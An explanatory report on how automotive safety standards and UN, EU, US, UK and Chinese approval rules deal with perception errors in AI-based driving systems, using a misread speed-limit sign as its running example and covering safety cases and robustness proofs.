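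As a guide, ISO 26262 associates C1 with at least 99% of drivers being able to avoid harm, C2 with 90% to 99%, and C3 with fewer than 90%. A team that argues for C1 because any driver can press the brake is assuming that the driver knows there is a reason to. A driver following the van would not know until it turned off, and might then have only a second or two to react. If fewer than 90% of drivers would avoid a pedestrian in that time, the right rating is C3 and the level rises from B to D.

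In the simulator study of silent failures, drivers took over in about 85% of cases, which would be C3 at face value. The comparison is rough because the 85% is an average over six hazards, which a team would rate separately, and because taking over does not always mean avoiding harm.

A higher level requires stricter development and testing methods. It can also require a lower rate of random hardware failures that could violate the safety goal. The target at level D is fewer than one per 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at level B. Neither requirement makes the network better at reading a sign in glare, and even a chip that never fails will run the same weights and produce the same "50".

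Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how an assumption about the driver can make a hazard seem unimportant. They use the example of a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road next to a motorway, but the software mistakenly locates it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car then computes a wrong path and leaves its lane.

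Their HARA rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2, and assigns it QM on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. The ratings add up to 6, so the table gives QM anyway. But a driver who trusts the car's offer may not realize it is mistaken, and a controllability rating of C3 would raise the level to A. For autonomous vehicles, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues instead that some actor, by default the automated system itself, must make sure that the vehicle does not operate outside its ODD.

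Abbaspour and colleagues then assess the same hazard under ISO 21448. Severity and controllability are both above zero, so the team has to assess the remaining risk, whatever the integrity level. They conclude that a QM rating does not show that an AI component is harmless. This follows from the definitions, since an integrity level measures only the risk from malfunctions. Their example does not show how common the problem is, because they assume that the remaining risk is too high rather than measuring it.

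### Hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. Some insufficiencies are gaps in the specification. In ISO's example, the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody included it. Other insufficiencies are performance limits, such as a sensor's range or a network's accuracy.

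An insufficiency does no harm until a condition on the road activates it. ISO calls this condition a triggering condition. In one ISO example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's limited accuracy. For the sunlit sign, the triggering condition is the angle of the sun. It leads to a wrong output from one component ("50"), then to hazardous behaviour by the whole car (speeding up), and then to harm if someone is crossing and nobody regains control in time.

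The team starts with the specification, identifies hazards, sets a criterion for acceptable risk, and looks for insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. It then improves or restricts the function, tests it, decides whether to recommend release, and keeps watching for problems once customers are using it. The team also sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) numbers them as follows. The examples are illustrations.

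| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clean 30 sign in daylight, which the car reads correctly in tests | Area 2: a 30 sign in low sun, which the car misread in tests |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a faded sign that nobody tested, which the car would read correctly | Area 3: a new sign coating that nobody tested, which the car would misread in wet weather |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Discovering the problem with the coating moves it from area 3 to area 2, but doesn't by itself make the car safer. The team still has to address it, for example by retraining the network or having the car follow the lower of the speed limits given by the sign and the map.

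Perturbations that people overlook are especially likely to stay in area 3. Engineers find triggering conditions partly by thinking about what makes driving difficult, so they will list fog, snow and darkness. They have no reason to list a sign that looks readable to them, as it would to drivers. Tests can find such cases, but a team cannot count the scenarios it has not thought of.

After listing a triggering condition, the team needs to say how much of it the car can tolerate. *When and How Severely* (2026) treats sensor noise as a triggering condition for driving models that turn images and language into actions. The paper reports that a single noise limit for all driving was too strict for four of the six scenarios tested, and proposes a separate limit for each. It also sorts the resulting errors into six severity bands. The bands can distinguish two kinds of perturbation that cause the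 same average error in the car's path, one through mostly slight deviations and the other through mostly severe ones. This is more informative than a single table entry for "sensor noise", but like other noise tests, it is weak evidence about glare or stickers.

ISO 21448 also covers misuse by drivers. It classes falling asleep in a Level 2 car as indirect misuse, because this does not cause the car's error but makes the error harder to control. In its example of a car with a camera that detects inattention, harm occurs only if one condition triggers a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and another condition prevents the camera from detecting the inattention.

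Suppose the wrong path occurs on one trip in 1,000, the driver is inattentive at that moment one time in 10, and the cabin camera misses the inattention one time in 20. If the three failures are independent, they coincide on one trip in 200,000. But low sun that confuses the car's front camera may also shine in the driver's face and disrupt the cabin camera. If the cabin camera then misses the inattention half the time, all three failures coincide on one trip in 20,000.

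A driver who is watching the road but has no cue is not misusing the car. ISO 21448 still covers this problem, because its scope includes displays and controls that confuse users or leave them with a poor grasp of the situation. It also covers remote assistance that can lead to hazards, which would include a worker's wrong answer about a school bus. An analysis that considers only inattentive drivers therefore omits part of the standard's scope.

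### When the driver believes the car has read 30

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, offers a way to describe that driver. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works. The analysis has four steps:

1. The team states the losses and hazards it wants to prevent, such as a car exceeding the limit where people cross.
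2. It draws the control structure, showing who or what controls the car and what information each controller receives. The driver and the software both appear in it.
3. It looks for unsafe control actions, including actions that someone fails to take or takes too late.
4. It asks how each unsafe action could come about.

In the example, the unsafe action is that the driver does not brake when the car starts to accelerate towards 50. Each controller in an STPA acts on a model of the situation, and for a person this model is a set of beliefs. The driver reasonably believes that the car has read 30, because the sign is clear, the car has been driving at 30 and no warning has sounded. But the software has recorded a limit of 50. The team can list this mismatch as a cause without treating the driver as a faulty component.

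A failure analysis can then lead to a requirement, for instance that the car must announce a higher speed limit before it accelerates. An experiment would need to test whether this works, since displays had weak results in the simulator study.

STPA has an advantage when nobody knows what will trigger the error. The team can start from "the software records too high a limit" and plan for it, whether the cause turns out to be glare, a sticker or something nobody has thought of. STPA can also help find the causes, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German paper, uses it to search for triggering conditions. But the method does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show that a risk is acceptably small. It also depends on someone thinking of the error to begin with.

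### When someone wants the car to fail

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, uses a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). A team lists what needs protection, such as the integrity of the camera data, and describes how an attacker could compromise it. The team then rates the impact and feasibility of each attack, combines these into a risk level, and decides whether to reduce or accept the risk. It rates feasibility instead of frequency because past accident rates do not predict what an attacker will do.

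Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, propose running a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) and a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) side by side on the same perception system. They apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks in cars with Level 3 or higher automation: poor generalisation to new situations, heavy demands on computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness.

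Under lack of robustness, the HARA includes an adversarial example that causes a crash or a missed detection. Its controllability is rated C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. The TARA includes a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network see an empty road. The impact is high and the feasibility is medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, so the risk is rated high. Under lack of explainability, the HARA gives a rating of C3 with the reason "driver unaware of malfunction". The same judgement applies to the sunlit sign.

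A joint analysis makes it harder for the safety and security teams to each assume the other is handling a problem. It also shows that the two teams may rank problems differently. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, a fairly minor safety problem but a more serious security one.

The ratings are much less well supported, because Pavlitska and colleagues assigned them by their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts. They call this the main limitation of their work. Getting close to a vehicle is also not enough for an attack to succeed, since most of the altered signs on the parking roof had no effect on the cars. A feasibility rating should reflect both whether someone can place the sticker and whether it is likely to work on an unfamiliar car.

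Pavlitska and colleagues also apply ISO 26262 beyond its scope when they use HARA, because the standard covers malfunctions. A network that gets a new situation wrong has usually not malfunctioned, so its errors fall under ISO 21448. They chose HARA and TARA because the main standards require them and lay out their steps clearly. This is convenient for a carmaker that already has teams for both, but an integrity level derived this way gives little indication of how often a working network will be wrong.

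### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a car that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by random hardware errors, systematic errors or output insufficiencies in AI elements. An output insufficiency is a wrong or inadequate result from a component that is working as built, such as the "50" on the sunlit sign.

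The specification provides a model for tracing AI errors to their causes, with sections on the chain of cause and effect, classes of root cause and the effect of each error on safety. An engineer investigating the sunlit sign might trace the "50" to the network's limited training on signs in low sun, then to a lack of such images in the training data, and finally to a written requirement that did not include them. The engineer would then correct the requirement first, because collecting more images to the same requirement would leave the same gap.

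Data therefore gets its own lifecycle, which runs from requirements and design through checking to maintenance and includes a safety analysis of the dataset. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a two-way link between each safety requirement and the data requirements that support it. If the car must read signs in low sun, developers should be able to find the images used to train and test it for this. Before deleting those images, they should also be able to see which safety requirement depends on them.

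ISO acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed rules on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. Instead, each project has to build an assurance argument, a structured set of claims and evidence that its AI components are safe enough, as part of its wider safety case. Much therefore depends on who writes the argument and who checks it.

The specification also covers work after release: collecting data from cars on the road, regularly reassessing the assurance argument, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving a network before it goes back into use. Reapproval matters because retraining changes the weights, so a new version may read signs correctly in low sun but misread some that the old one got right.

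Abbaspour and colleagues give example AI safety requirements for software that checks whether the car is inside its ODD. At least five times a second, the software must calculate a confidence score that the car is inside. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing the car within 100 milliseconds. The software must also be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.

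Those last two figures are far apart. Five scores a second make 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. The requirement makes sense only if the figures count different things, such as single scores and whole episodes, and a real project would have to specify what each one counts. The threshold also misses confident errors. A similar rule for signs would have accepted the sunlit sign, which scored 0.84. The researchers suggest raising the threshold to 0.85 if tests show too much risk. This would barely catch that error and would miss the same one at 0.90.

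Hazard and risk analysis lie outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) notes that the specification takes the analysis of the whole vehicle as finished before work on the AI begins. If that analysis assumed a driver who would notice a wrong speed limit, the AI team inherits the assumption. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for relying on someone having already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into measurable targets, such as error rates, for each AI component. It adds that nobody has a settled way to do this for Level 3 systems.

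The specification is easier to apply to a part with simple inputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. That case study needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 because the system has no complex sensors. Software that reads signs with a camera would also need ISO 21448.

These documents are likely to change. ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision and gave ISO/PAS 8800 the same status on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects that would begin a full international standard on AI safety in road vehicles. Part 1 would cover definitions and concepts, and Part 2 would cover general requirements. Both are at an early stage.

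### Safety or security?

If a football fan puts a club sticker on a speed-limit sign and cars misread it, the error falls under ISO 21448, which covers the effects of a car's surroundings, including roadside infrastructure. An identical sticker placed to make cars misread a sign is a deliberate attack, which points to ISO/SAE 21434, even though the network makes the same mistake for the same reason.

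Deliberate perturbations can be treated as a security matter because attackers, unlike weather, can repeat an error on purpose and adapt to fixes. Suppose a certain pattern of light and dirt makes one car model misread a sign once in ten million kilometres. A safety team might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker who learned the pattern could reproduce it every day at the same busy junction, and could try something else as soon as the carmaker fixed it. A safety team would not predict this from accident statistics, whereas security teams are used to opponents who adapt. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, note that researchers usually classify adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

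Yan and Yin argue that SOTIF work should include malicious signs and obstacles because they are part of the environment in which a car has to operate, and the weaknesses they exploit overlap with the uncertainty and unusual situations that SOTIF teams already study. They also suggest using some deliberate perturbations to imitate bad weather or sensor failures in tests. This could reveal weaknesses cheaply, but a team would still have to show that the imitation resembles real rain or glare.

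It is also impractical to leave the problem to security teams alone, because many of their tools are designed to keep intruders out of a car's software and communications. Someone who alters a sign does not break into anything, and the car receives a genuine image of a real object, so encryption and passwords do not help. Most of the remedies are ones that a safety team would choose for glare, such as better training data, a second source for the speed limit or a slower response to a sudden change.

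The two views differ more over how to estimate the risk than over how to fix the problem. One team can test the network against both stray and malicious stickers and fix the weakness once. But it has to estimate the likelihood of each separately, because records of ordinary driving can show how often stray stickers appear on signs, not how often someone will try to cause a crash.

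## What approval rules require and leave open

Before a car goes on sale, someone has to decide that the risk of it misreading a sign is low enough. Under type approval, the system in the EU and Britain, a public authority examines a representative vehicle and the manufacturer's documents before sales begin. Under self-certification, the US system, the manufacturer declares that its cars meet the federal standards, and the regulator can investigate and demand a recall later. Either approach can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

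The UN rules on driver assistance and automated driving set no limit on how often a car may misread a sign. They differ mainly in who is supposed to notice the mistake.

### Driver assistance: the driver has to notice

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems at SAE Level 2 and has been in force since 22 September 2024. UNECE hosts the forum where governments write common vehicle rules.

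The regulation uses "shall" for what the drafters expect a system to do every time, and "shall aim to" for what outside disturbances may sometimes prevent. Reading the speed limit falls under "shall aim to", so a car that misreads a sunlit 30 sign as 50 hasn't necessarily broken the regulation.

The car must always display the speed limit it has determined. When that limit changes, it must also alert the driver with a sound or vibration, which the driver can switch off permanently. Suppose the sunlit sign marks the start of a 30 zone on a road where the limit was 50. If the car misreads the sign as 50, it detects no change and gives no alert at the entrance to the slower zone, where a driver is most likely to be going too fast. If the same sign were a reminder halfway through the zone, the misreading would count as a change from 30 to 50 and trigger the alert.

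Drivers can partly protect themselves by setting a maximum speed by hand. The car must keep that maximum if it is lower than both the old and the new limit it has read. The regulation also allows, but does not require, carmakers to let the driver confirm or reject each change before it takes effect.

UNECE's provision on system boundaries, the conditions within which the system is designed to help, comes closest to addressing silent failures. If the system detects that it has crossed a boundary, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and tell the driver. If it cannot detect a boundary, the manufacturer must document this and satisfy the authority that it does not affect safe operation. A manufacturer could write that low sun sometimes makes signs unreadable to the camera, that the car cannot always detect this, and that the driver will see the sign anyway. An authority might accept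 this, although a driver who sees the sign still doesn't know how the car has read it. The declared boundaries will also not include any perturbation that the manufacturer has not thought of.

Everything the system does must also remain controllable for the driver, taking reaction time into account. The controllability paragraph doesn't specify what share of drivers must be able to cope, whereas ISO 26262 gives guide figures. In the simulator study of silent failures, drivers took control an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision. An authority considering that study would have to decide for itself whether that was enough.

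In the introduction to the regulation, UNECE warns that the better a system is, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it. The system must therefore monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, and eventually stop the car if the driver does not respond to warnings. But UNECE concedes that such monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

The authority's evidence comes from an audit of the manufacturer's documents and from tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer then monitors the cars in use. The regulation defines a safety-critical occurrence as a collision in which someone needs medical help or in which airbags or similar devices deploy, so driving past a school at 50 in a 30 zone without hitting anyone does not count.

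### Automated driving: the car has to notice

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum approved two closely related texts for automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's type approvals.
Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the US.

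As of early December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July, and the treaty gives member countries six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would take effect roughly one month after the vote, which was too early for Regulation 185.

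Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect country by country. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give written notice if it decides it cannot.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives the central principle: an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, sets out what the manufacturer must do to show this:

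- It must run a safety management system, meaning audited company procedures for safety from development to the end of the car's use.
- It must describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, and test the ADS on tracks, on real roads and in simulation. It also has to show that its simulations are credible.
- It must submit a safety case arguing that any remaining risk is not unreasonable.
- After release, it must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

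The car must also store safety-related data about its own driving. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Nobody in the car has to watch the road, so that duty falls on the ADS. The draft requires it to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. A speed limit sign is relevant even with a streak of sunlight on it, so the rule covers the misreading, but only by stating the required outcome. Sidley notes that the text has no objective, quantitative performance requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page from a database of vehicle rules, records a meeting at which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks.

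Comparing the car with a human driver also leaves the matter open. A careful driver reads the sunlit sign easily, so the car does worse on that sign, but it might still do better over a year. Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers have nine crashes through inattention and one through misreading the road, while automated cars have two and four. The cars have 6 crashes instead of 10, but four times as many from misreading the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the careful driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. An authority could therefore accept the lower total or ask about the four crashes caused by misreading the road.

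### Reporting an error that looks like normal driving

Once the cars are on the road, perception errors can also be hard to classify for reporting. Proposals for the UN guidance sort reportable problems by type. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises system failures as involving lost redundancy, broken hardware or reduced computing power. None of these occurs when a working network misreads a sign, so the error fits better under other headings in the guidance, such as a performance limitation within the declared ODD or a repeated departure from the driving requirements.

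The manufacturer has to find such an error before it can report it. The car's record will show a limit of 50 and a speed of 50, which looks like lawful driving. A search of the fleet's data for speeding would miss the error unless the manufacturer compared the recorded limits with a map, or learned from a complaint or police report where to look.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN group with research on safety performance indicators, which are measurements that may reveal danger before anyone is hurt. The research used SHRP2, a large US collection of recordings of people driving their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash would score as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch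 of normal driving about 88% of the time. The figure for time to collision was 0.832. These indicators could help find cars that follow too closely because they misjudge distance, but they would miss a car speeding down an empty street because nothing is in front of it.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, with the European Transport Safety Council, are already proposing amendments that would require the ADS to check, before it hands over, that the user can physically reach the controls, is looking at the right areas and has responded properly. The car would also have to stop any film or game it provides when the handover begins. These changes would make a Level 3 takeover safer once the ADS or the user has started one, but they would not help with a silent failure, which does not trigger a takeover.

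Britain has asked the group to consider what an ADS should do when expected remote help does not arrive. The school bus case in Austin was a different problem, because the help arrived but was wrong. Britain also found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, so a manufacturer may have a clear duty that the authority has no agreed way to check. The group's next session begins in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its agenda includes the safety-case and reporting provisions.

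### How a safety case can miss a perturbation

The UN rules depend heavily on the safety case, so how engineers build one matters a lot. The best-known guide is UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for claims, arguments that support them, evidence for the arguments, and independent assessment. It includes long lists of topics to consider, with sections on perception and machine learning, but does not prescribe particular tests or set pass marks. The UN's working group on AI has put UL 4600 on its reading list, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

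For a robotaxi that has to obey speed limits, part of the argument might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The network reads limit signs correctly in the ODD | 99.5% correct on 20,000 labelled images | The images include enough signs in low sun |
| The car notices when it cannot read a sign | Tests with covered and blurred signs | A sign that the network misreads also gets a low confidence score |
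| A map corrects the remaining errors | Comparison of the map with real signs over 500 km | The map is up to date, and the car trusts it over the camera |

The argument can fail even when each piece of evidence is sound. If the test images were mostly taken at midday, the first claim doesn't cover the sunlit sign, which was read as 50 with 84% confidence. The second claim doesn't help because that score is high. Only the map could then reveal the error, and it won't if the council lowered the limit last week and the map still shows the old one.

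Carmakers seldom publish their safety cases in full, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, presents a complete one for a research system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. Its radar tracks an object ahead, and when a collision is near, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. The researchers limited its ODD to a straight rural road in daylight with at most one pedestrian.

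SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. It starts with the safety requirements for the whole system, uses them to derive requirements for the network, and from those derives requirements for the training and test images. The test results become evidence for the original safety claim. One requirement was that SMIRK's network miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Others concerned robustness, for instance to variation in people's size and pose.

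A perturbation that appears nowhere in this chain can escape it. Suppose the network misses 5% of ordinary pedestrians but every pedestrian in a shirt with a certain printed pattern. If one test image in 200 shows the shirt, the overall rate is

0.995 × 5% + 0.005 × 100% ≈ 5.5%

The network passes, although it never detects a person in that shirt. If no test image shows the shirt, the measured rate stays at 5% and nobody has a reason to look for the problem. Engineers could add a requirement about printed clothing once they knew about the problem, but another pattern could cause the same failure.

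SMIRK also has a "safety cage", a check that rejects images unlike those used in training. It is mainly meant to prevent needless braking. If it rejected an image of a real person because their shirt looked unfamiliar, the car would not brake and the driver would have to.

Other systems share this fault with SMIRK, but outsiders can examine SMIRK's safety case because its developers published it. An assessor learns very little from the conclusion of a safety case alone. It is more useful to know which changes to the image the team considered, how it chose them, and what the car does when it meets a change that is not on the list.

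### The UN's working group on AI

A separate UN group is preparing a non-binding reference document on what can go wrong with AI in cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the group's draft of 12 May, which lists "lack of robustness" among the risks of models and their training, and "limited failure detection" among the risks in operation. In the sunlit sign example, lack of robustness would explain why the car reads 50, and limited failure detection would explain why the error goes unreported.

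The list has been disputed. In comments dated 1 June 2026, France supported keeping the entries on adversarial input manipulation and unreliable uncertainty estimates. Two industry bodies, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for suppliers, proposed merging or removing other entries. A US carmakers' group did not want the document to pre-empt future regulation. Germany and Japan went furthest towards firm rules by proposing requirements on datasets, test criteria and thresholds.

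The group substantially revised the draft at its June meeting and limited its examples to driving functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*. The group asked for another year and aims to submit a formal document in June 2027.

In October, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an AI management system, similar to those they already run for safety and cybersecurity. It would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. The Dutch paper presents it as a way to avoid separate AI test procedures for each product and a new approval for each updated model. This could speed up repairs, because a carmaker that discovered the problem with low sun could retrain its network and send the new version to every car without waiting for an authority's approval. But the authority would then depend on the manufacturer's own checks to catch any errors introduced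 by the retraining.

Japan raised a different concern in the UN group on automated driving: that it is hard to reproduce the behaviour of end-to-end systems or trace the cause of an accident. It suggests identifying the main issues, then discussing requirements specific to such systems, and only then drafting amendments. A rule requiring only a sign-reading test would be hard to apply to a model that never outputs a speed limit, because the tester would have to judge it by how fast the car drove.

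It is unclear whether UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, covers deliberate perturbations such as a sticker on a road sign. The regulation, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to have a certified cybersecurity management system and to assess the risks for each type of vehicle. Its annex of example threats deals mostly with software, data and communications, and mentions interference with sensors but not altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider relevant risks that are not in the annex, so an authority could ask about a sticker on a sign. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could reply that the sticker does not alter any component.

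### Europe, the United States, Britain and China

Of the rules compared here, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes closest to mentioning the sunlit sign. It covers fully automated vehicles in set areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from, among other things, false or missed detections and disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight. Its definition of critical scenarios also mentions low sun that dazzles cameras. Manufacturers have to show that their safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, so they would struggle to argue that glare was outside the scope.

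However, the regulation does not apply to Level 2 cars, and a definition does not specify how much glare a system must tolerate. Under the regulation, whether risk is unreasonable also depends on how the overall risk compares with that of manual driving, which allows the same trade-off between kinds of crash as the UN benchmark. While the vehicle is stationary, staff outside it may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes, but the ADS still does the driving.

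The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit about deliberate perturbations. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. But the Act largely exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Article 15 may therefore shape a later regulation on automated driving, but a type-approval authority cannot refuse a car today for failing to meet it.

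The US has no federal safety standard specifically for automated driving. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. It also notes that the text is less prescriptive than the typical US vehicle standard, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. NHTSA is pursuing its own standards. In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described a plan to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated cars, with tests to measure them. He wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends.

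NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 and plans to accept comments for a year. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, and verification with advanced testing methods. Until binding rules exist, the main federal check on perception errors is incident reporting, an investigation and possibly a recall, the process applied to Tesla's driver assistance and Waymo's school bus failures. This process can deal with an error that nobody predicted, but only after it has happened on the road often enough or badly enough to attract attention.

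Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is clearer about who is responsible for a self-driving car than about what the car must perceive. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act requires safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised car drives. A person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on, but must take over when it issues a transition demand. If a car misread the sunlit sign and issued no demand, the company would be responsible for the speeding. That gives the company a strong reason to find such errors, though the Act does not specify how. In 2025 the government aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

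China has chosen a binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists its start dates as 1 July 2027 for new types of vehicle and 1 July 2028 for all types. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the car must manoeuvre into a minimal risk condition. China's representative told the UN group in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions. The Chinese rules may therefore show sooner than the UN texts whether detailed requirements work in practice.

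### Would a robustness test help?

Supporters of outcome-based rules argue that regulators should specify how safely a car must drive and let its makers choose the method. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who run US state vehicle agencies, backs the global regulation's focus on performance for this reason. A fixed test can become outdated, and engineers may tune a system to pass it. If an authority had used the altered signs from the parking-roof experiment as an approval test, most combinations of car and sign would have passed, but the results would have been little evidence of how the cars would handle signs altered in other ways.

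A numerical test can also be too lenient to be useful. The EU's separate rules for speed-limit warning systems do require the system to show the right limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test. But a car could be wrong for 10 kilometres in every 100 and still pass, and the result would not show whether all the errors occurred in low sun.

But a requirement is also weak if nobody can measure the required outcome in advance. Morrison argues for objective standards because they let a manufacturer "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Authorities benefit from the same certainty. Without common tests, one authority may demand a thousand images of signs in glare while another accepts a paragraph about driver supervision, and under the 1958 treaty either authority's approval counts in both countries.

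Specific tests are easier to justify for natural changes. Low sun, shadows and partly hidden signs are common, people handle them well, and testing them does not require predicting what an attacker will invent. An authority could make its test scenes harder to tune for by keeping them secret and changing them each year. It could judge the car's movement instead of the network's output, so that the test also worked for end-to-end systems. Deliberate perturbations are less suited to a standard test and probably belong in the safety case, where the manufacturer has to explain which ones it tried and why. Passing the test would establish a minimum, and the safety case would still have to cover changes the test left out.

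Approval also has to account for cars of one model sharing the same software. If the network misreads a sign at a certain angle of the sun, every car of that model that passes at that hour may make the same mistake, whereas occasional misreadings by human drivers are scattered over the day. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could limit the harm from an error that both the manufacturer and the authority had missed, if someone noticed the pattern.

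## What a mathematical proof of robustness covers

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, which cover only the images used, but a mathematical proof can cover every image in a stated set, including images no camera has recorded. The set usually contains every image within a distance ε of a chosen image, as measured by some norm.

Let F(x) be the label that a network chooses for an image x. The network is locally robust at x, with bound ε, if

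F(x′) = F(x) for every image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i

"Locally" means the claim concerns one starting image and its close neighbours. There are too many neighbours to check one at a time. A colour picture of a sign measuring 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. If each value can stay the same or move one grey level up or down, there are 3^2700 possible pictures, a number with almost 1,300 digits.

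A program called a verifier calculates with the whole set of inputs at once. It works with the margin, the score of the chosen label minus the score of a rival label. If the margin against every rival stays above zero across the set, the label cannot change.

### A proof with two pixels

An invented network has two inputs, x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and each can change by up to ε = 0.1. Then x1 lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The network has a single unit, h = max(0, x1 − x2), which is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), meaning that it replaces negative sums with zero. Since x1 − x2 lies between 0 and 0.4, so does h. If the margin is 0.5 − h, it lies between 0.1 and 0.5. It therefore stays positive, which proves that the label stays the same for every permitted pair of inputs.

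Passing ranges through a network layer by layer like this is called bound propagation. The claim would be false for ε = 0.2, because the input x1 = 0.8, x2 = 0.2 gives h = 0.6 and a margin of −0.1. One such counterexample is enough to disprove robustness.

Now suppose the margin is 0.1 + h − h, which always equals 0.1. A verifier that treats the two copies of h as independent will combine the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and get a range from −0.3 to 0.5. Because that range includes negative numbers, the verifier cannot prove that the margin is positive, even though it always is. The same problem arises in real networks when many units depend on the same pixels and their effects partly cancel.

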